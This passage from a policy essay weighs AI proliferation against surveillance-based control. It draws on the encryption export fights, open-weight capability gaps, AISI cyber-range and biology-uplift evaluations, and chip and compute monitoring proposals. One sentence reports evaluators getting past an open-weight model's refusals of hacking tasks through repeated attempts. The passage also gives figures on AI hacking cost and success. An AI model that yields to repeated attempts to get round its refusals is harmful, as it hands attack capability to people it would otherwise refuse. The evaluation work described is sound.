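Congress had asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to study encryption policy. Its committee included a former attorney general and a former deputy director of the NSA. Thirteen of its sixteen members received secret briefings, and they concluded that the public could debate the policy sensibly without the classified material. The committee's 1996 report found that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm. It recommended that no law restrict encryption within the United States and that the government gradually relax export controls without abolishing them.

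This seriously weakened the official position, because the government could no longer reply that its critics would change their minds if they knew the secrets.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, along with a paper explaining it. The State Department told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995, and in 1996 a federal judge, Marilyn Hall Patel, ruled that source code is speech and that the licensing scheme unconstitutionally restrained it in advance. In May 1999 an appeals court agreed by two votes to one. The majority objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion to refuse a licence, faced no firm deadline and did not have to defend a refusal in court.

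The ruling never became a binding precedent. The full appeals court withdrew it to hear the case again, and the government changed the rules before the new hearing. Under regulations issued in January 2000, companies could export retail encryption of any strength to most countries after a single technical review, and programmers could publish source code after notifying the government.

Hagemann's *The Crypto Wars Are Here Again* treats the relaxation of export rules that began in 1996 as the effective end of the fight. Under the 1996 rules, though, companies could export 56-bit products for two years only if they promised to develop a way for the police to recover keys. The government later dropped that condition under pressure from the software industry, foreign competition and the courts. These pressures coincided, so nobody can say which was decisive, but the Clipper chip had failed in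 the market before any court ruled on encryption.

### The consequences of giving up

Strong encryption now protects card payments, medical records and private messages. New America's *With Encryption Once Again under threat* says the decision to let it spread prepared the way for the internet economy's growth in the early 2000s. Weak encryption outlasted the export rules that had required it. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the old export-strength keys, and that an attacker could trick some browsers into using them.

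Police have complained ever since that they are "going dark". In *Doomed to Repeat History?*, Kehl, Wilson and Bankston (2015) saw the 1990s dispute returning in demands for access to encrypted products. The next year, the FBI asked a court to make Apple help unlock an iPhone used by Syed Farook, who had carried out a mass shooting in San Bernardino. The FBI dropped the case after an outside firm unlocked the phone. Brookings' *A brief history of U.S. encryption policy* treats the FBI's demand as part of the same history as the Clipper chip.

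Some police complaints about encryption were exaggerated. In 2018 the FBI admitted that it had greatly overstated the number of phones it could not open. It had claimed almost 7,800, but The Washington Post put the true figure at between 1,000 and 2,000. In 2014 American judges authorised 3,554 wiretaps, and investigators reported encountering encryption in 25 and failing to read the messages in four. The wiretap figures probably understate the problem, because police have little reason to apply for a wiretap they expect to fail.

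Other losses from encryption are real. When Meta began encrypting Messenger chats by default in December 2023, it could no longer scan their contents for images of child abuse. Police have partly made up for such losses by hacking particular targets. In 2020 French and Dutch police hacked EncroChat, an encrypted phone network popular with criminals, and Europol later counted more than 6,500 resulting arrests. Such hacking takes effort, which limits how many people the police can watch.

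Requiring companies to give the police access to communications has its own dangers, as a recent intrusion showed. A 1994 American law requires telephone companies to build their networks so that the police can carry out wiretaps. In October 2024 newspapers reported that hackers working for China, known as Salt Typhoon, had penetrated several large American telecommunications companies and reached the systems that handle court-ordered wiretaps. A foreign spy service with such access can learn which of its agents the FBI has identified. The hackers also took call records in bulk and targeted the phones of people in both presidential campaigns. American cybersecurity officials then urged people to use encrypted messaging. The FBI gave similar advice, although it preferred "responsibly managed" encryption that companies can open under a court order.

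The Salt Typhoon hacks are weaker evidence against police access than they first seem. The hackers exploited ordinary weaknesses such as unpatched equipment and poorly protected accounts, so they would probably have got in without the wiretap systems. Clearer evidence comes from Greece, where in 2004 and 2005 unknown intruders secretly switched on the wiretap function built for the police in Vodafone's network and listened to more than 100 phones, including the prime minister's. The two cases suggest that any system able to open everybody's messages, or to log everybody's AI use, will attract spies whom its designers cannot reliably keep out.

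On this record, the National Research Council was right. The police lost some evidence but found other methods, and the public gained protection against criminals, foreign governments and its own government.

### How far open-weight models trail

The danger of letting AI models spread depends on what open-weight models can do, and they follow closed ones closely. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap on 3 December by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first matched the best open-weight model's score on an index of general capability. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

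Other measurements give somewhat different answers. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the length of the tasks that models can complete. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from a research organisation, separates general ability from hacking, as does AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

| What the test measured | Date | Gap |
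|---|---|---|
| General capability (Raschka) | December 2026 | 93 days |
| General capability, average since January (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Length of tasks completed (Mozilla) | September 2026 | About 4.4 months |
| Hacking (AISI) | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The true gap may be larger. *How far behind are open models* compared public tests with private ones, which developers cannot train for, and concluded that public tests understate the gap by almost half. Developers also have stronger models they have not released. On hacking, AISI found that the gap had narrowed from 6–10 months in 2025, but Epoch AI's later figure suggests it has not kept shrinking.

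AISI describes the gap as preparation time, during which defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools without safeguards. The safeguards on the open-weight models AISI tested hardly slowed its testing. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some hacking tasks, but AISI got past the refusals with a few repeated attempts.

### An attack on a simulated company

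In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then spent five months on a harder network called Zero Energy, which it built with the security firm SpecterOps. Unlike earlier simulations, Zero Energy had no planted weakness for the model to find.

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that the two closed OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy in every completed run. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, taking a median of 15.4 hours and $168 of computing. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

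The test conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network during the attack, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. Irregular, a security company that also tested the earlier model, found in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the new model could threaten real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Many hospitals, schools and small firms have much weaker defences than those targets.

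If open-weight models stay six or seven months behind closed ones at hacking, by about June 2027 anyone will be able to download a model that hacks as well as GPT-6.2 Astra. That is an extrapolation, and AISI warned in July that its measurements did not show whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps that closed models had made that spring.

Open-weight models can already do harm. Firefox's developers publish the code of a security fix before most users receive the update. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight successor to GLM-5.2, had worked out the original flaws from such fixes and produced working attacks on six versions of the browser, at about $1,000 per version. Each attack needed only one click from the victim. Software companies can respond by shipping updates faster, which doesn't require restricting the model.

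### Novices in a biology laboratory

Biology is harder to test, because a model that answers questions well may be little help with laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest randomised trial of whether models help novices do such work. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, spent eight weeks in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to the leading closed models of mid-2025, with safety filters off, while the other 76 could use only the internet. The tasks resembled steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one.

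Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Experts and skilled forecasters had expected 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group to succeed. At the actual success rates, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further through the procedures and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the trial tracked.

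*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found a much larger effect on computer-based tasks, where AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. In mid-2025, then, models improved beginners' knowledge much more than their hands-on skills.

The trial's models are now well over a year old, and judging by the gaps in the table, open-weight models overtook them by about mid-2026. The trial therefore gives some reassurance about abilities that have already spread, but much less about current models, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate. The trial also gave participants a stocked laboratory, which an amateur would first have to assemble.

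### The case for resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that governments should prepare to withstand misuse instead of trying to keep AI scarce. They think scarcity would be impossible to maintain because the knowledge is widespread and the cost of training a model to a given ability keeps falling. They also think enforcing it would require increasingly intrusive measures and concentrate AI in a few companies, where one breach or bad decision could affect everybody.

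They add that the model is often the wrong place to stop misuse. A fraudulent email looks much like a genuine one, so a model asked to write it cannot detect the sender's intent. The recipient's email provider can see that the same message went to thousands of strangers and block it. This defence works whether the attacker used a closed model, an open one or no AI.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, calls his version defensive accelerationism. He wants inventors to speed up technologies that favour defence, such as vaccines, air filtering, secure software and tools for checking information. He argues that places that are easy to defend, such as mountainous Switzerland, find it easier to stay free. Montenegro is also mountainous, but in Acemoglu and Robinson's account it had feuding clans and a weak state, so defence may protect a free society without creating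 one. Buterin does not rely on defence alone, and has also proposed a way to pause the world's largest computers in an emergency.

The Intelligence Curse also proposes hardening the world instead of centralising AI. It argues that perhaps the largest technical weakness in cybersecurity is old code in organisations without technical expertise, particularly code that runs physical infrastructure. Its remedies include using AI to rewrite this code and fitting ultraviolet lights in ventilation systems to kill germs. It calls for the state to fund this work on the scale of the American programme that produced Covid vaccines.

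Most of these resilience measures collect little information about individuals. Ventilation lamps collect none, and a sewage test samples a whole district at once. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, such measures could strengthen the state without weakening society, which makes them much safer for liberty than monitoring what people do with their computers.

The weakness of relying on resilience is that attackers can adapt faster than defenders. According to The Next Web, Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of SaferAI, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly through important industries because institutions are cautious. That caution also slows hospitals' defences, while criminals don't face the same institutional checks.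 Resilience therefore works best when defenders have a head start, which the delay between closed and open models currently provides.

### Hammond's slow governments

Resilience also needs a government able to organise and pay for it. Samuel Hammond, one of Bullock's co-authors, doubts that democracies will have one. *AI and Leviathan* (2023), his series of essays for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, opens with a scenario in which everybody suddenly owns cheap glasses that see through walls and clothing. The glasses would catch some cancers early but would be a disaster for privacy and security. The harm would come from everyone having the same power, even if the state did nothing.

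Hammond then argues that constitutional rights would push the most invasive monitoring into private hands. The Fifth Amendment would stop American police from forcing a suspect to take a nearly infallible AI lie detector test. The law also restrains employers, but it would be impossible to enforce if software could detect lies in a secret recording of a worker's face. Since companies also adopt AI faster than governments, he expects liberal states to grow weaker relative to the rest of society and, once they notice, to be tempted "to clamp down in a totalitarian fashion".

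His third essay for FAI imagines a government that adapts too slowly. AI-assisted lawsuits overwhelm the courts, regulators can no longer track the economy, and people buy security from companies instead. Private cities scan every vehicle at their gates and test the sewage for engineered germs, while neighbourhoods run their own facial recognition. People who cannot pay live outside. In this future, uncontrolled spread leads to mass surveillance by landlords and employers, whom residents cannot vote out.

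Hammond calls this informed speculation, and his best evidence is the small example of ride-hailing apps. They reduced taxis' share of trips in markets such as New York from about 90 to about 10 per cent in five years, replacing a public regulator with companies that rate their own users. One of his assumptions already looks doubtful. He expected the gap between open and closed models to widen by about 2030, but so far it has stayed at a few months. He also cites a historical counterexample. Between 1817 and 1905 the railway and the telegraph made it easier for American politicians to monitor distant officials, and the federal bureaucracy grew as a result. AI could likewise make governments stronger.

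The aftermath of the encryption dispute supports his concern about private power, because defeating state controls did not prevent surveillance. Strong encryption protected messages in transit, but companies collected enormous amounts of data about their users, and American agencies bought some of it from brokers without a warrant. For this reason, a keynote speech published by Signal, which makes an encrypted messaging app, warns privacy campaigners against repeating the strategy of the 1990s.

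Hammond wants governments to use AI themselves, give up functions that it makes obsolete and agree on a new balance between state and citizen, rather than simply restrict the technology. An agency that could find and repair weak hospital networks would fit that advice.

### How far the encryption analogy goes

Foreign supply poses almost the same problem for controls on open-weight AI as it did for controls on encryption. If the United States banned the release of open weights, it could stop Amazon from publishing models like Ergo, but Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is about three months more advanced, would remain available. American users would have a reason to switch to Chinese models, much as foreign customers had a reason to avoid American encryption. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

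The legal precedent from encryption is less secure for open-weight AI. The appeals judges in the Bernstein case protected source code partly because programmers use it to explain ideas to one another. Nobody reads billions of model weights that way, so a court could reasonably treat publishing them as distributing a machine.

The largest difference between encryption and open-weight AI is that encryption mostly protects its user. Ransomware gangs do use it to lock their victims' files, but criminals usually use it to hide. A model that can break into networks can harm strangers directly, and its owner can run many copies at once.

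Encryption also favours the defender because adding one bit to a key doubles the attacker's work and adds almost none for the user. Hacking with AI gives defenders no such advantage. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 per network, a gang could attack 1,000 networks like Zero Energy for $168,000. Each company could spend the same $168 to find its own weaknesses first, but it would then have to fix them and test the repairs while keeping the business running.

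Software can improve permanently because a repaired flaw stays repaired. Defenders are worse off in biology, where a vaccine takes months to develop, test and distribute. The encryption precedent is therefore a good argument for publishing ordinary models, a weaker one for publishing models that are very good at hacking, and a poor one for publishing any model that could really help an amateur make a pathogen.

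A mistaken release is also harder to correct than a mistaken restriction. The government relaxed export controls on encryption when they turned out to do more harm than good, but a developer who publishes a dangerous model cannot retrieve it. This supports delaying a few especially dangerous releases until defenders have prepared, though a temporary restriction can become permanent if nobody has to renew it.

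Governments can oversee the development of leading AI models in a way they could not oversee encryption software in the 1990s. Zimmermann wrote PGP on his own computer, and any competent programmer could have done something similar. Training a leading AI model still takes thousands of advanced chips, so officials who want to act before a dangerous model exists can inspect a small number of data centres without looking inside people's homes.

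## Monitoring AI chips and large training runs

Inspecting a few data centres is the narrowest of the three scales of monitoring, and a free society could probably tolerate it. But the number of sites worth inspecting may grow, because training a model of a given ability takes less and less compute. Judging a proposal to monitor chips therefore requires considering both what it collects now and how many people it would have to cover in five years.

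### Why chips are the favoured point of control

AI developers need data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are hard to control because anyone can copy them almost for free. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), which became the founding statement of "compute governance", argued that compute is easier to control. A large training run is detectable because it needs thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a lot of electricity. Compute is excludable because chips are physical objects that a seller can refuse to supply. Officials can count chips and operations. A handful of companies dominate the hardest steps in making chips, such as building the machines that print the circuits, so a government can reach almost the whole supply through a few firms.

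Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of the world's AI computing power. Officials could therefore monitor most of it without asking anything of laptop owners.

Compute is a poor guide to danger in some fields. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, describe how researchers at a small drug company used AI to search for toxic molecules and found 40,000 candidates within hours, some predicted to be far deadlier than the nerve agent VX. The molecules were only predictions, but a rule aimed at giant training runs would not have covered the work.

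The 2024 paper's nineteen contributors disagreed about which controls were desirable. They acknowledged that compute governance could threaten personal privacy, leak commercial secrets and concentrate power. Their first proposed safeguard was to exempt small-scale computing. The table lists the main kinds of monitoring that they and others have suggested.

| Proposal | What it collects | From whom | Who sees it | Status in early December 2026 |
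|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Who owns advanced chips, how many and where | Chip makers, sellers and owners | Export-control officials | Proposed; some American exports need a licence |
| Location checks | Roughly where each exported chip is | Chips, makers and owners | Companies, then officials if they suspect smuggling | In a US defence bill awaiting final passage |
| Cloud customer checks | Identity, purpose and chip use of large customers | Cloud companies | Cloud companies, then officials | American plans ended in January 2025 |
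| Reports of large runs | Compute used, risks and serious incidents | AI developers | European Commission | Law in the EU above 10²⁵ operations; American duty ended in January 2025 |
| Limits inside chips | A count of operations | Chips | Whoever issues the chips' permits | Designs without a working prototype |

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, distinguishes between checks on where a chip is, who uses it and what they use it for. Each check is more intrusive than the one before.

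### Registers and export licences

The United States has controlled exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Sellers apply for a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, so officials learn who is buying but not where the chips go afterwards. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, proposed that BIS use its existing powers to require a notice whenever a company exports, re-exports or transfers ownership of a controlled AI chip. Those notices would form a register of American chips abroad. Sastry and colleagues also discussed an international register.

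Such a register would contain business records and little about individuals, but it might not improve enforcement. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that BIS has so few resources that stopping smuggling has proved almost impossible. More data would not help BIS if it cannot follow up the leads it already has.

Governments also change what they want to control. The United States now lets Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China case by case, but Congress is moving to bar sales of the next generation, Blackwell, for at least 18 months (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Tang and Tran (2026, *A Changing Export Control Landscape*) judge that the H200 sales help Chinese companies train leading models in the short term without weakening China's effort to make its own chips. If that effort succeeds, American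 officials will lose much of their ability to monitor Chinese computing, because their leverage depends on American designs.

The executive branch can change these controls without waiting for Congress. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to close a loophole in AI chip exports (Dille 2026, *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*). It was an "interim final rule", which an agency can bring into force before it hears public comments.

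### Finding out where a chip is

A server at a known place can check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the signed answer. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 km away. A chip in Singapore can answer a Singapore server in a millisecond or two, but a chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 km away, would take at least 38 milliseconds. The check distinguishes the two countries without revealing which building the chip is in.

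IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* concludes that location checks would be feasible and fairly cheap to add through software. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from a research centre at Georgetown University, also favours them, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. CSET expects the checks to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, at an affordable but not trivial cost. But it warns that the method has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. CSET calls it indisputable that AI chips are already being diverted to China and other unauthorised countries, although nobody knows how many.

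The Chip Security Act would require checks on exported chips. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination. The department could accept inspections or company statements instead of pings, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections and does not require them to be unannounced.

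The chip industry's trade association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him in technical discussions, though never in writing, that the company could easily meet them.

The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported on 9 December that the House had included the bill in the final version of the annual defence legislation, which Congress expected to pass within days. Support had grown after senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive about whether its chips had reached China illegally.

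Critics compare the bill with the Clipper chip. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies that Clipper let the government read private messages, whereas these checks show only where a chip is. It adds that companies would hold the data and alert the authorities only when they had credible evidence of smuggling or tampering. The first point is right, because the rough position of an industrial chip abroad reveals almost nothing about a person. The second is weaker, because under the third-party doctrine officials can often obtain a company's records without a warrant, so the law would need to limit access explicitly. CSET recommends that an independent body certified by BIS run the servers, mainly to avoid conflicts of interest.

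Officials have begun tracking AI chips without waiting for a statute. In August 2025, Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* quoted a Reuters report that American authorities had secretly placed tracking devices in selected chip shipments. A public tracking system with published rules would be easier to challenge in court than secret trackers.

Barnett goes further and proposes that new chips should have to prove their location to work at all. Location reporting alone gives officials information, but this requirement would also let whoever ran the system disable a customer's computers. A foreign government, or a domestic company out of favour, would have good reason to fear that power.

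### Cloud companies and their customers

Most organisations that use advanced chips rent them. To bill customers, cloud companies already record which chips each one uses, for how long, and how much power and network capacity the work consumes. Ansari's (2026) engineering review of 20 monitoring and enforcement methods, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates these records as usable now. Their main gap is that a cloud company cannot see what its customers do on their own machines or with a rival provider.

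Know-your-customer rules would add the customer's identity, owners, key staff and stated purpose to the information collected. Ansari describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim to limit how many customers this would affect. Cloud companies would count each customer's chip-hours, without looking at the customer's data or code, and raise a warning only when the total reached a set fraction of a legal threshold.

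A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 56 million chip-hours on chips that each perform 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. A student who rents eight chips for a month uses 5,760 chip-hours, about one ten-thousandth of that. A warning threshold in the millions of chip-hours would affect almost no customers, unlike the $10,000 threshold for cash reports.

Without a high threshold, monitoring would produce many false flags. Software that infers from power and network use whether a job is AI training has been 95 per cent accurate in tests with cooperative users. Suppose a cloud company runs 100,000 jobs, 1,000 of them AI training, and the software is right 95 per cent of the time about both kinds. It would correctly flag 950 training jobs and wrongly flag 4,950 others, so about five in six flags would be mistakes. A company that over-reported, as banks do, would report every flagged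 job.

The United States came close to adopting such rules. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 directed the Commerce Department to require cloud companies to identify foreign customers who trained large models. The department proposed a rule in January 2024 but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order a year later. Because the customer checks never took effect, the order is weak evidence for Ansari's claim that governments can run such a system.

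### Reports of large training runs

The same order did require developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and owners to report computer clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second, or roughly 100,000 of the chips then in use. For models trained mainly on biological data, where officials worried about a particular danger, the threshold for a run was only 10²³ operations. That would keep about 26 chips busy for 90 days, which a university department could manage, so the order already covered developers much smaller than the giant companies.

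The main legal threshold is now in the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. These duties give the Commission information about the model rather than its users. The rules may apply even to a model that the developer keeps in-house, according to Andrš (2026), *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*.

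Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can evaluate a model, restrict access to it and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, and the act will take full effect in 2028 (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025, updated October 2026).

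The Commission's unit for evaluating models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). An agency that small is more likely to miss violations than to oppress anyone. It also relies on the developers' own figures. Ansari points out that no jurisdiction can independently check how much compute a company used or whether it disclosed every training run. Nuclear inspectors in Iraq before 1991 similarly depended on what the government declared.

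### Limits inside the chips

Some engineers want the chip itself to enforce the rules. In a design by James Petrie, thousands of security blocks on the chip each hold an allowance of computing that shrinks as the chip works. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops until its owner obtains a new permit. Ansari reports that each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would need fewer than 400 million, or less than 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion on Nvidia's H100.

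The cheapest alternative uses counters that the H100 already has, but engineers built those to find faults, not to resist tampering by a determined owner. Another design puts a separate processor in a sealed enclosure to monitor everything entering and leaving the chip. This design would be easier to protect, but a single failure could defeat it. None of these designs had a working prototype when Ansari wrote. He cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough of the world's chips to have the feature.

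A counter collects very little information, so this proposal seems to involve little surveillance. The danger is that whoever issues the permits can stop a company, a newspaper's computers or a foreign country's data centres by refusing a renewal, without ever learning what the machines were doing. Sastry and colleagues suggest that several parties might have to agree before a risky training run could proceed. This would make such a refusal harder to abuse if the parties were independent, which Clipper's two key-holders were not. Buyers abroad are already suspicious. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that its H20 chips could track their location or shut down remotely, which Nvidia denied.

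### A threshold that keeps falling

Suppose a government wants to know about every attempt to train a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today. A chip running at 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second performs about 3.9 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days, so a developer needs about 25,700 chips to finish the training run in that time. At $2 per chip-hour, renting them would cost about $111 million. Few organisations can do this, and their data centres are easy to find.

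Now suppose the compute needed for a fixed capability halves every eight months, the rate that Bullock and colleagues cite. Five years contain 7.5 halvings:

10²⁶ ÷ 2^7.5 = 10²⁶ ÷ 181 ≈ 5.5 × 10²³ operations

That takes 142 chips for 90 days, and the rental cost falls to about $614,000. The machines would draw roughly 200 kilowatts if each chip needed 1.4 kilowatts including cooling. Training the 2022 language model BLOOM drew an average of 150 kilowatts. Ansari notes that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. The government would have to watch universities, start-ups and medium-sized companies, and it could no longer identify them by their electricity use.

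The eight-month halving time is an old estimate. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Anson Ho, February 2026) gives a best guess of a tenfold fall each year, or a halving every 3.6 months, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50 times a year. The table applies these rates to the same run. Its last column also assumes that chips double in speed every two years, which makes them about 5.7 times faster after five years.

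| Yearly fall in compute needed | Operations needed after five years | Machines needed at today's speed | With faster chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | 804 chips for 90 days | 142 chips for 90 days |
| 2.8 times (halving every 8 months) | 5.5 × 10²³ | 142 chips for 90 days | 25 chips for 90 days |
| 10 times | 10²¹ | 1 chip for 23 days | 1 chip for 4 days |
| 50 times | 3.2 × 10¹⁷ | 1 chip for 11 minutes | 1 chip for 2 minutes |

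Epoch AI's best guess is that within five years, anyone with one good chip could train the model, so a rule tied to that capability would have to monitor everyone with such a chip. The number of chips needed would fall to 142 after 27 months.

### How far to trust the estimates

The last row of the table is absurd, which is a reason to doubt the other rows too. A rate measured over a few years can't be expected to continue unchanged for five more. Ho makes a similar check on his own figure. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold yearly gain would make the later model about a million times more efficient to train, and he doubts that the changes in design can explain a gain that large.

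Other measurements also vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2 to 6 times a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds about 3 times for running models, after removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds a median of about 10 times across cases ranging from 2 to 400, but calls the method quite unreliable. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest overall figure, about 60 times. MIRI, where Barnett also works, has long argued that advanced AI is extremely dangerous, but Ho's upper bound is almost as high.

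The cause of the gains also matters, because gains that appear only in huge runs are of little use to someone with 142 chips. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 came from two changes that help more as a training run gets larger. Ho calculates that this implies a gain of 2.23 times a year at the scale of recent models, which would still leave the developer needing about 470 chips after five years. The paper's experiments were far smaller than real training runs, though, so its evidence is suggestive at best.

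Better data, including text that stronger models generate, is another likely cause. In "distillation", a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. One early example kept 97 per cent of the larger model's abilities with 3 per cent of the training compute. Distillation requires an existing larger model, so a small developer who depends on it cannot overtake the leaders. How far the threshold falls may therefore depend partly on how freely the leading developers let others use their models' output.

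Even on cautious estimates, a rule cannot keep one capability out of reach indefinitely. If efficiency doubles each year and chips also get faster, the number of chips required falls to 142 in five years.

### Rules tied to the frontier

The alternative is to watch whoever is training the largest models. A rule might cover every run at least a tenth as large as the biggest so far. The *International AI Safety Report* estimates that compute for the largest runs has grown about fivefold a year, so the threshold would rise at the same pace. Only a few firms would ever cross it, which would keep the number of people under surveillance small.

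The drawback is that the rule stops covering older capabilities as its threshold rises. Suppose the largest run today uses 10²⁶ operations, so the threshold starts at 10²⁵. As the threshold rises, the compute needed to match today's best model falls. The two meet after about seven months at Epoch AI's best guess of how fast compute requirements fall, or after ten months if requirements halve every eight months. After that, anyone can train a model as capable as today's best without telling the government.

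A fixed threshold such as the EU's 10²⁵ operations would cover new models that match today's best for about a year if the computation needed to reach a given ability falls tenfold annually, or for 2.2 years if it halves every eight months. It would also cover more developers as chips improve, much as the American rule on cash reports widened over time. A run of that size takes about 2,570 chips for 90 days now and would take about 450 of the faster chips in five years. Ansari notes that the EU's AI Act lets the Commission update the figure but contains no formula for doing so, and that one group of researchers has recommended raising it to 10²⁶ with regular reviews.

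Supporters of frontier rules accept that the rules only buy time. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown argued in 2023 that the developers with the most compute usually discover new capabilities first, and everyone else catches up later. If governments learn of a dangerous ability when it first appears, they can prepare defences before it spreads. This argument is stronger for hacking than for engineered pathogens, because defences against pathogens take longer to build.

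A frontier rule also assumes that the leaders keep their models closed. Open-weight models already trail closed ones by only about three to seven months, and a frontier rule lasts about that long or longer. Open-weight developers train on large clusters, so a rule could cover them, but Z.ai and the maker of Kimi K3.1 Pro are in China. Without Chinese participation, an American or European frontier rule would help officials see what is coming but do little to delay it.

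### What holding the line would require

Barnett rejects a policy that lets capabilities spread after a delay. He thinks some future models, especially ones able to do AI research, will be too dangerous for anyone to have, and he wants governments to keep the option of stopping their development. His plan would ban training runs that use more than a set amount of compute, move all sizeable clusters into monitored data centres and have states verify one another's compliance.

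He acknowledges that the plan would grow. As training became more efficient, governments would have to lower the limit and monitor smaller clusters. If developers learned to train one model across many small sites, internet providers might have to look for suspicious traffic, or intelligence agencies might search for the operations. To slow these efficiency gains, governments would restrict research, perhaps by tracking scientists and regularly interviewing them about their work. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) supports the view that limits on chips would not be enough, since only very tight limits would greatly slow such research.

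This is how a register of chips could lead to something like the plutonium state that Ayres and Jungk feared, with mathematicians among the suspects. The interviews would be less sweeping than Bostrom's freedom tags because they would cover only a fairly small profession. But they would police ideas, and they would put under scrutiny some of the people best able to tell the public that the government was wrong about AI.

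Barnett recommends acting early with steps that impose little burden today, such as tracking chips, keeping chip production in a few places and requiring developers to report dangerous abilities. As in Ayres's argument about plutonium, governments never have to hunt for copies of the most dangerous models if they prevent those models from existing. Each copy might need only a few chips to run, compared with 10,000 to 100,000 for training.

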